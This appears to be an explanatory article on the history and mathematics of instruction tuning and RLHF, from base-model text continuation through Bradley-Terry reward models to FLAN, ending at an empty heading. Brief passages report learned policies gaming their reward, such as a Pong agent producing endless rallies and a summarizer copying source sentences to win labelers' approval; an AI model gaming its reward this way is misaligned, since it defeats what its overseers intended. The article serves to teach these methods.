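# Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback: how language models were trained to follow human intentions

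## Why a text predictor does not do what its user asks

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods for training a language model to do what people ask. Developers apply them after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because what pretraining produces differs from what users want. Everything developers do after pretraining to shape a model's behaviour is called "post-training". A Google team published FLAN, one of the first instruction-tuned models, in 2021. In January 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human-written answers and human judgements. ChatGPT made RLHF widely known when it came out that November.

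### Tokens, predictions and pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 of them, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Most common English words are single tokens, while the German *Energieinhalt* ("energy content") takes three in an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook. The model is a neural network, a very large calculation whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a run of tokens, it computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. In the textbook's illustration, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result,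 until it picks a special token that marks the end.

Pretraining sets the weights. At each position in a huge body of text, the training program checks what probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and charges it a loss:

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it based on everything before it. A correct token with a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, and one with a probability of 0.08 gives a loss of 2.53. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. Pretraining can be so large because nobody has to label the text, since the right answer is always the token that actually comes next. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (another name for the adjustable numbers) and was trained on more than 15 trillion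 tokens. Most of the training tokens for models of this kind come from the web.

The result is a base model. It holds a great deal of knowledge because knowledge helps with prediction. For example, it is hard to complete "The square root of 4 is" without some arithmetic, or "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" without some literary history. But the formula above only rewards predicting the text of documents well, and has no term for a user or a request.

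### Continuing a document instead of answering

A base model treats the prompt, which is the text a user types in, as the start of a document and outputs a likely continuation. Sometimes that continuation is an answer. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", where "Charles" is a very probable next token because the web has many question-and-answer lists in this format.

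A question gives a base model a weaker clue about what comes next than a half-finished statement does, because questions can be followed by things other than answers, as on worksheets, in exam papers and in forum posts that nobody replied to. A base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Italy?", as a quiz sheet would. A user of the forum at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, described a similar case in a post titled *Beginner question*. He had asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model, for the capital of Germany, and it produced a multiple-choice item with the options Columbus, Atlanta, New York and Denver, followed by "Answer: A". He reasonably expected the model to know about Berlin, and it may have known, since this output doesn't show otherwise. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that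 OLMo-2 1B, another model of about the same size, immediately continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris", then went on to the languages of France.

Making a text predictor larger does not solve this problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows two responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, John McCain, an executive order on faith-based organizations, a gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by post-training the same base model, says in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and that he served from January 20, 2001 to January 20, 2009. Both responses contain the right name, but the base model follows it with what looks like scraped web text, the kind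 of text it learned to predict.

The failure is plainer with instructions. In the best-known case, GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another instruction of the same sort, about explaining gravity. An early GPT model, told to translate "The small dog" into French, wrote that the small dog crossed the road. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, and it produced three more story assignments. When they asked what a certain list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options with no answer marked.

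These examples deserve some caution because Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts, though not the outputs, to make a point. They also note that GPT-3 answers the question about code roughly half the time, so a base model lacks reliability more than ability. The同 problem also appears in a recent small model, Ministral-3-3B. When Barolo ran its base and instruction-tuned versions side by side, the base version still treated the instruction as text to complete. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, found a statistical trace of the rambling when they compared base models with their post-trained versions across several families. In base models, the average uncertainty per token often fell as outputs got longer, which means the text grew more predictable and redundant. Post-training mostly pushed that relationship the other way.

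Ouyang and colleagues trace all of this to the training objective. They call it *misaligned* because "predicting the next token on a webpage from the internet" is a different goal from following the user's instructions "helpfully and safely." Making the model bigger therefore will not fix the problem. A larger network trained on the same loss matches the statistics of web text more closely, and in web text quiz questions still tend to follow quiz questions. Scale adds knowledge and skill, which matter a lot once the model has the right task, but it does much less to give the model that task.

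### What "aligned with human intentions" means

Ouyang and colleagues divide what a user wants from a model into explicit and implicit intentions. Explicit intentions are those the user writes in the instruction, such as to translate a text into French in two paragraphs. Implicit intentions are those a user would rarely bother to write down, such as that the answer be true and not be biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the same distinction in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), where he spoke of intentions "stated and unstated".

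The second kind is easy to miss until a model gets it wrong. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 did answer the question this time. But it said the pumpkin would pull the ball in and the ball would bounce off, because "a pumpkin is a strong magnet".

The InstructGPT team borrowed a more practical standard from a 2021 paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* defines an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless. A *helpful* assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, is concise, asks for details it needs, and redirects misguided requests. For example, it should probably suggest other options to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. An *honest* assistant is accurate, including about its own abilities, and calibrated, so that claims it makes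 with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A *harmless* assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, takes care with sensitive advice, and refuses to help with something like building a bomb, even when the request is disguised.

Askell and colleagues chose the words "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" partly because they are easy to remember. They admit that all three criteria are "at least somewhat subjective" and expect them to conflict. Honesty and helpfulness are also hard to measure. A model is honest if its outputs match what it "believes", but nobody could determine what a network believes, so Ouyang and colleagues instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether its statements are correct. To judge helpfulness, the labelers (the people OpenAI paid to write and judge responses) had to guess what the user wanted, and they could be wrong because they had not written the prompts. Even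 so, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts the criteria among the most prominent and influential frameworks for assistants, and Anthropic's follow-up, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), describes them as a pragmatic definition.

Ouyang and colleagues say that their training aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than with "human values". A model could follow its user's intentions perfectly even if those intentions were bad for everyone else. The harmlessness criterion is meant to prevent this, but it does not fit well in a definition based on intent, because someone who asks for bomb instructions does not implicitly intend a refusal. The criterion replaces what the user wants with what other people may reasonably demand, and the definition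 gives no rule for choosing between them.

### Getting by with prompts

Before post-training was common, users of a text predictor had to write prompts whose most likely continuation was the output they wanted. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI described this as users having "coaxed" GPT-3 with carefully engineered text.

The main technique was few-shot prompting. A zero-shot prompt contains only the request, while a few-shot prompt puts some worked examples first. For translation, it might list three English phrases, each with its French translation on the next line, then "The small dog" and a blank, so that the likeliest continuation is French. The paper that presented GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), tested the model on prompts like this, with each task laid out as a document to finish. A reading-comprehension item became a passage,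 then the word "Question:" and the question, then "Answer:" and a gap. The examples seem to work mainly by showing the task and the format. Jurafsky and Martin cite experiments in which examples with wrong answers still improved results.

A general-purpose prefix could replace examples of each separate task. For a fair comparison with InstructGPT, two of the OpenAI researchers held a contest to find the best text to put before any instruction to GPT-3. Each spent an hour and submitted two candidates, and an automatic score picked the winner. Labelers preferred GPT-3 with the prefix to GPT-3 without it. Askell and colleagues wrote a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations between a person and a well-behaved assistant. Two of them wrote it quickly, without tuning. Their models often avoided harmful behaviour when given this prompt, although none of the conversations showed a refusal.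 The prompt's benefits grew with model size.

So prompting worked better than one might expect, but it was unreliable and left less room for other text. The Anthropic prompt took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens that those models could take in at once. It also made small models worse at other tasks, perhaps because it confused them. Askell and colleagues doubted that a prompt could do more than call up some blend of what was already in the training text, including its pretences. For example, a model imitating a helpful human assistant may imply that it can book a flight.

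The brittleness comes from the mechanism. If the output depends on which documents the prompt resembles, then small changes of wording can matter enormously. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) isolates the effect with a model that met each country's capital in one form only, "The capital of X is", followed by the name. The test was to ask for the same facts in sixteen wordings. Six of them, averaged over eight training runs:

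| Wording of the request | Correct capital |
|---|---|
| Indeed, the capital of X is | 99.5% |
| The capital in X is | 89.1% |
| The capital city for X is | 54.6% |
| The seat of government of X is | 35.9% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% |

Recall improves, though unevenly, as more of the tokens just before the answer match the training sentence. GPT-3 had presumably seen the well-known capitals in many phrasings, so its recall of them would vary less with the wording of the prompt. For rarer facts and more unusual tasks, users had to find a wording that worked by trial and error. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* suggests, as a test of success, that a truly helpful model should do as well with only a request as an unaligned model does with examples.

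### Changing the weights

Examples in a prompt do not change the model's weights, so their effect ends with the conversation. Fine-tuning makes a lasting change. The developer continues training the pretrained model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, usually by a little, and these changes make whole styles of continuation more or less likely.

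Askell and colleagues showed how close prompting and fine-tuning are. They fine-tuned a model so that its predictions without the long prompt matched those it had made with it, a procedure they call context distillation. The model then kept the good behaviour without the prompt taking up input space.

InstructGPT's fine-tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, too little to teach GPT-3 much. OpenAI therefore described it as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach with prompts. Lambert holds a similar view of light post-training, but thinks it applies less well to recent leading models, whose post-training is much heavier.

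Researchers used two methods to fine-tune the base model. In instruction tuning, they train it to reproduce good responses to many kinds of written instructions. In RLHF, people choose which of several responses they prefer. Researchers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model until its responses score well under the second model.

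## Learning a reward from human comparisons, 2017 to 2020

RLHF began with simulated robots and video games. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy. Reinforcement learning works well when someone can write a formula for the reward, as in a game that keeps score, but for many tasks nobody can. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The formula would have to calculate from the robot's sensor readings whether the table is clean, and a simple version will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences*, warned that getting a complex goal "a bit wrong"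 can lead to dangerous behaviour.

A person can sometimes demonstrate the task instead, but that is hard when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. A person can also watch the agent and reward it directly. Lambert traces RLHF back to systems of this kind, such as TAMER, in which people scored an agent's actions and a model learned from the scores. However, agents in 2017 needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone would pay a person to watch. People can often recognise good behaviour that they can neither perform nor define, so Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two attempts was better and learned the reward from their answers.

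### Backflips and Atari games

Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy acted in a simulated world, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more of the reward predicted by a reward model, a neural network that scores behaviour. The policy never had access to the task's real reward. In the second, the program cut pairs of one- to two-second clips from recordings of this behaviour and showed them to a person, who marked one clip as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. In the third, the program refitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far and sent the new scores back to the policy.

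Most of the labelers were contractors who got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. With 700 comparisons per task, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 comparisons the agent still improved a lot on most of the seven games. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro it beat an agent trained on the real score, because agents rarely overtake other cars by luck and the labelers gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each of these results with human labelers comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

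Christiano and colleagues also taught behaviours for which no reward formula existed, judging the comparisons themselves. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, and another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. Overall, they reported, people had judged about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and the computing cost about $25, so further savings on labels would not have helped much.

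The timing of the comparisons also mattered. In a test with simulated labelers, Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the reward model had not been trained on. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies.

### How choices become scores

A comparison only records a winner, while reinforcement learning needs a number. To get from one to the other, Christiano and colleagues used a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose that every item has a positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the item's score. Then, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$,

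$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Chess's Elo system works the same way, estimating who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, using the same kind of loss as pretraining:

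$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Say the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose A with a probability of 73%. If the labeler does, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler chooses B, to which the model gave only 27%, the loss is 1.31. The loss also changes more steeply in the second case: its slope is 1 minus the probability of the actual choice, so the surprising choice pushes the two scores 2.7 times as hard. Other gaps work out as follows:

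| Score of A minus score of B | Chance that A wins | Loss if the labeler picks A | Loss if the labeler picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

These formulas use only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same predictions and losses as 1.5 and 0.5, so a score means nothing by itself. With text, labelers compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change the loss either. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether a good answer to one question is better than a good answer to another. The size of a gap is meaningful, since a gap of 0.5 corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response.

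Christiano and colleagues changed the formula to allow for careless answers by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under the original formula, a reward gap of 10 gives the weaker clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a single slip by a labeler adds 10 to the loss. With the change, the weaker clip always has at least a 5% chance, and no single answer can add more than 3 to the loss.

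### From clips to summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. The policy was now the language model itself, which chose one token at a time. The reward model started as a copy of the same network, with a new last layer that outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Because reading the prompt takes time, labelers picked the best of four outputs rather than two. The formula extends to this case by making each output's chance of being picked equal to its share of the combined strength of all four.

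In two easy tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a novel, cheerfully in one and with vivid physical description in the other. After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, labelers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

The model scored higher on summarization, but it mostly copied from the source text. After training on 60,000 labels, it wrote summaries of news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit that labelers preferred to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. It copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Labelers slightly preferred a program that just copied the first three sentences of the text to the model. The researchers had told labelers to mark down inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate.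 By the researchers' count, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from this model were accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. They also suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

So the reward model had learned what the labelers preferred rather than what the researchers wanted, as OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledged. When choosing one of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

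A year later, a team with several of the same members set out to improve the data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added a summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). To limit the effect of length, they kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. Ziegler and colleagues had gathered labels continuously while the model trained, which made it hard to catch poor work in time, so the new team sent out large batches instead. They trained labelers on examples with explanations, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Labelers compared two summaries at a time. Before seeing the post, they had to write down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities.

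This produced 64,832 comparisons. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labelers agreed with them 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce the Reddit users' own summaries. The team then fitted a reward model to the comparisons and trained the summarizing model to score well on it, using an algorithm called PPO and a penalty for output that differed too much from the fine-tuned model's. Labelers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate. They preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries even more often, partly because these were longer than the human ones, but after a correction for length the figure was still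 about 65%. This model was trained to summarize only Reddit posts, yet it did almost as well on news articles as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

The team also tested the reward model separately. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. When labelers made small edits that improved a summary, it scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, close to the 84% rate at which a second group of people preferred the edited version. The reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When the edits made a summary shorter, it favored the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, counts words shared with a reference summary. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on the imitation models' summaries, but only about 50%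 of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the Reddit experiment on Pythia, a family of openly available models, and found that the method again worked better with larger models. The original experiment did not settle whether comparisons were the best use of the labelers' time. The labelers had spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, while the imitation models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and for free. A fair test would have required paying the same labelers to write good summaries for the same number of hours. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it would have cost too much.

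### Why ask for comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10, which seem to offer more information than comparisons but caused several problems. Good labelers used the scale differently, so the researchers had to convert between their ratings. When most ratings were 7s and 8s, a careless worker could pass the quality checks by always answering in that range. Ratings also drifted during training, as labelers got used to the improving model's better outputs. Comparisons avoid most of these problems, because a strict labeler and a generous one can still agree on which of two summaries is better.

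Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores. To test whether comparisons had any advantage beyond this consistency, they used a program to supply perfect labels of both kinds. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons still worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither kind was consistently better.

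Demonstrations have a different weakness, which is that a labeler has to be able to write a good response. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a review for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Stiennon and colleagues also point out that the loss used to imitate demonstrations does not distinguish between an invented fact and a harmless synonym, and that it teaches the model to copy poor examples along with good ones.

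### What the formula assumes

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that everyone judges quality on the same scale and departs from it only through random error. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each pair differs in score by about 1, so A and C differ by about 2 and A should beat C 88% of the time. If labelers preferred C to A, perhaps because a different flaw stood out in each pair, no set of scores could fit all their choices.

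Lasting disagreement between people is a more serious problem. Stiennon and colleagues describe a post by a bride who dreads shopping for her dress because her mother left when she was 14 and she fears crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose a summary that covered more of the post but wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. Three chose one that was accurate but left out most of the story. The formula would fit this split with a score gap of about 0.29 and treat the two summaries as nearly equal. But if those three people always put accuracy first, their choice was not an error, and collecting more labels would only measure how many people hold each preference.

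Much of the disagreement over summaries seems to have been of the milder kind. Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% on pairs they had discussed, although discussion can also make people conform. Stiennon and colleagues expected more trouble on tasks where people disagree about what a model should do.

Liu, Shi and Sun review several repairs that statisticians have proposed. The simplest gives each labeler a reliability number $\beta$, and the chance of choosing A becomes $\sigma(\beta(r_A - r_B))$. If A scores 1 point higher than B, a labeler with a $\beta$ of 2 picks A 88% of the time, and one with a $\beta$ of 0.5 picks it only 62% of the time. Careless labelers therefore count less than careful ones. This method still assumes that all labelers would rank the responses the same way if they took enough care, and that each person is equally reliable on every subject. Later versions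 let reliability vary with the type of prompt, or give different people different reward functions based on what is known about them.

Personal reward functions can represent real disagreement, but they raise the question of whose preferences to estimate, which more data cannot answer. Liu, Shi and Sun ask whether the goal should be to estimate average preferences, those of a subgroup, those of each individual, or a compromise that is robust to the differences. A developer who trains one policy for everybody has to choose, and does so implicitly if they fit a single Bradley-Terry model to pooled comparisons.

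Another objection is that it is hard to choose which pairs to show people. Under the formula, a comparison is most informative when the two responses differ in many respects and the outcome is uncertain. Other things equal, an evenly matched pair provides about 25 times as much information as one in which A is preferred 99% of the time. But people are least consistent on close pairs. In the summarization study, agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest pairs to about 85% on the easiest. Christiano and colleagues tried to pick informative pairs by training several reward models and choosing clips on which the models' predictions differed. On some tasks this worked worse than picking at random.

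The uncertainty in a fitted score is also hard to estimate. Statisticians can put error bars on Bradley-Terry scores for a fixed list of competitors, such as chess players. These methods do not carry over directly to language models, because a model keeps producing new responses and researchers choose which pairs to compare based on earlier results. Liu, Shi and Sun regard this problem as largely unsolved. A reward model may also fit the collected comparisons well and still misjudge the unusual responses that a policy finds when trained to score highly.

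Some newer methods don't give each response a single score. They train the policy directly to produce responses that people would prefer to those of a reference model, which allows for circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But Lambert reports that most preference training still uses Bradley-Terry reward models, and that none of the many variants has become standard. Meta, for example, changed the loss for Llama 2 so that a strongly preferred response had to outscore the other by a wider margin, then dropped the change in Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

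## Instruction tuning on public datasets, 2021 and 2022

Instruction tuning needs instructions paired with good responses, and writing many thousands of them from scratch is slow and expensive. Researchers in natural language processing had already built many labelled datasets that could be used instead. Each was made for one task, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and researchers usually trained a separate model for each task. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, turned 62 of these datasets into instructions with answers and fine-tuned one large Google model on the mixture. They called the result FLAN, for "Finetuned Language Net". They wanted to know whether a model trained to follow instructions on some tasks would also follow them on tasks it had not been trained on.

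### From datasets to instructions

The datasets fall into twelve clusters by type of task, including translation, summarization, sentiment analysis and closed-book question answering, where the model has to answer from memory. Another cluster is natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. A raw inference item contains only the premise, the hypothesis and a label, with no instruction telling the model what to do.

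Wei and colleagues therefore wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. A template is fixed wording with gaps for the text of an item. Take an invented item with the premise "Marta took the last train home on Friday" and the hypothesis "Marta travelled on Friday". One FLAN wording turns it into this:

> Marta took the last train home on Friday. Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "Marta travelled on Friday"? OPTIONS: Yes / It's impossible to say / No

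Another wording gives this:

> Premise: Marta took the last train home on Friday. Hypothesis: Marta travelled on Friday. Does the premise entail the hypothesis? OPTIONS: Yes / It's impossible to say / No

Both have the same target, "Yes", which is the text the model should learn to output. The training program picked one of the templates at random for each item. Up to three templates per dataset reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one.

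The list after "OPTIONS" solves a scoring problem. Earlier work compared the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no" and took the higher one as its answer. But a model can spread its probability over many ways of agreeing, so "yes" gets little even when agreement is the more likely answer overall. Listing the options indicates which answers are accepted. Tasks with free-text answers, such as translation, have no such list.

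Like other base models, FLAN's handled such requests badly, and it scored close to zero on most tasks that required writing text.

That base model, LaMDA-PT, has 137 billion parameters, and Google had pretrained it on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning took 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of the pretraining text. It took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's own chips. Because the datasets differed in size, the team used at most 30,000 examples from each and sampled from them in proportion to their size, counting no dataset as larger than 3,000 examples. This second limit meant that a dataset of 30,000 examples turned up 15 times as often as CommitmentBank, an inference dataset with only 200 training examples, rather than 150 times as often.

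### The loss, with the prompt masked

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but developers now usually apply it to the response only. Lambert calls this prompt masking. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the target answer, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The model still takes the prompt as input, which is why $x$ appears to the right of the bar. But the sum has no terms for the prompt's tokens, so the loss does not penalize the model for failing to predict them.

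Suppose the prompt asks for "The dog runs" in French and the target is "Le chien court", and treat each word as one token. With invented probabilities from before and after training, the calculation looks like this:

| Target token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| chien | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| court | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
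| Whole answer | 0.003 | 5.81 | 0.504 | 0.69 |

About two thirds of the initial loss comes from "Le", where the model must start translating even though web text would more likely continue in English. After "Le", "chien" is fairly likely because the base model has already learned French. In this example, training therefore changes which task the model performs more than it improves the model's French.

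Masking matters most when prompts are long and answers are short. An inference prompt might contain 100 tokens and its answer only one. Without masking, the answer would supply one of the 101 terms in the loss, and training would mainly teach the model to write passages and exam questions. Wei and colleagues describe a special token that separated inputs from targets, but they do not mention masking. Some other models of the period needed no mask because their design kept the input and output separate.

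### Why FLAN held out whole clusters

To test a model on tasks it was not trained on, researchers must decide what counts as a different task. Some earlier work required only that the test dataset be absent from training. Under that rule, a model could be trained on six inference datasets and tested on a seventh. A good score would then show that the model had learned inference, but would show little about whether it could follow a new instruction.

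Wei and colleagues were stricter, and left every inference dataset out of training when they tested on any of them. They also left out paraphrase detection, since two sentences that mean the same thing imply each other. The experiment took a lot of compute because each cluster under test needed its own fine-tuned model. "FLAN" in the results therefore refers to a set of models, each trained without the tasks it was tested on.

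The rule applies only to the fine-tuning data. LaMDA-PT had already been pretrained on trillions of tokens of web text, which might have contained test questions. The team searched for overlaps and found many, mostly in background passages rather than in questions paired with their answers. Scores on the examples without overlaps were not consistently lower than scores on the full test sets.

### What FLAN gained, and where it gained nothing

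FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. It also beat GPT-3 on 10 datasets when only GPT-3 had examples. These counts use whichever template did best on a small development set, which slightly favours FLAN. The scores below are averages over templates, with no examples in any model's prompt. They are percentages correct, except for translation, where they measure overlap with reference translations.

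| Test | Base model | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 |
| RTE (inference) | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 |
| ANLI, round 2 (inference) | 39.9 | 35.4 | 43.9 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 21.2 | 35.5 |
| StoryCloze (choosing an ending) | 79.5 | 83.2 | 92.2 |
| Winogrande (working out who is meant) | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 |

The base model is the better comparison because it differs from FLAN only in lacking the fine-tuning. To make the comparison fair, the team gave it GPT-3's prompts, which look like documents to complete, but did not adjust them for this model. Some of FLAN's gains are large but start from a low base, and others are disappointing, as on ANLI, where guessing would score 33.3.

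Some of the largest gains also look like the "unlocking" that OpenAI described. With five examples in its prompt, the base model scored 34.7 on French to English, almost as much as FLAN did with none. On one version of the quiz dataset TriviaQA, the base model's score rose from 18.4 without examples to 55.1 with ten, and FLAN scored 55.0 without any. Here instruction tuning seems to have replaced the examples, so the user does not have to write them. It helped more than examples did on StoryCloze, where the base model reached only 83.7 even with them. Adding examples to FLAN's prompts improved its average on every cluster and made its results depend less on the choice of template.

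FLAN did worst on commonsense reasoning and on coreference, the task of working out what a pronoun or name refers to. It beat its base model on only three of seven such datasets. Wei and colleagues point out that these tasks involve completing a sentence or paragraph, which models already learn to do in pretraining, so an instruction adds almost nothing.

Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation on their own instruction-tuned model, T0, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. When they removed the instructions from HellaSwag, a dataset of unfinished descriptions, T0's median score rose from 34% to 58%. But removing them from Winogrande made no substantial difference, so the explanation probably accounts for only part of the failure.

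### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Wei and colleagues then varied one part of the training at a time. They set aside inference, closed-book questions and commonsense reasoning for testing and trained on up to seven other clusters. Average performance rose with every cluster they added except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one added almost 10 points. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made hardly any difference, which surprised the team because they had written ten to stop the model from fitting one wording too closely.

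Instructions in ordinary language seem to help with new tasks beyond the benefit of training on many tasks at once. To measure this, the team fine-tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs and another on inputs with only a label in front, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". Averaged over four held-out clusters, FLAN scored 55.2, while the model trained on bare inputs scored 37.3 when tested with instructions. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the second model had not been fine-tuned on instructions, so their benefit seems smaller than the gap suggests. The model trained with labels scored 47.0 when tested with labels, which is a fairer comparison. It beat FLAN on inference, mostly thanks to a single test set of 56 questions, but scored 40.8 against FLAN's 56.6 on closed-book questions.

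The last experiment varied the size of the model. Instruction tuning substantially improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. The team suggested that a small model uses all its capacity on the 40 or so training tasks, while a large one has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. They had no direct evidence for this explanation, and results from other groups soon complicated it.

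### Longer instructions and more varied ones

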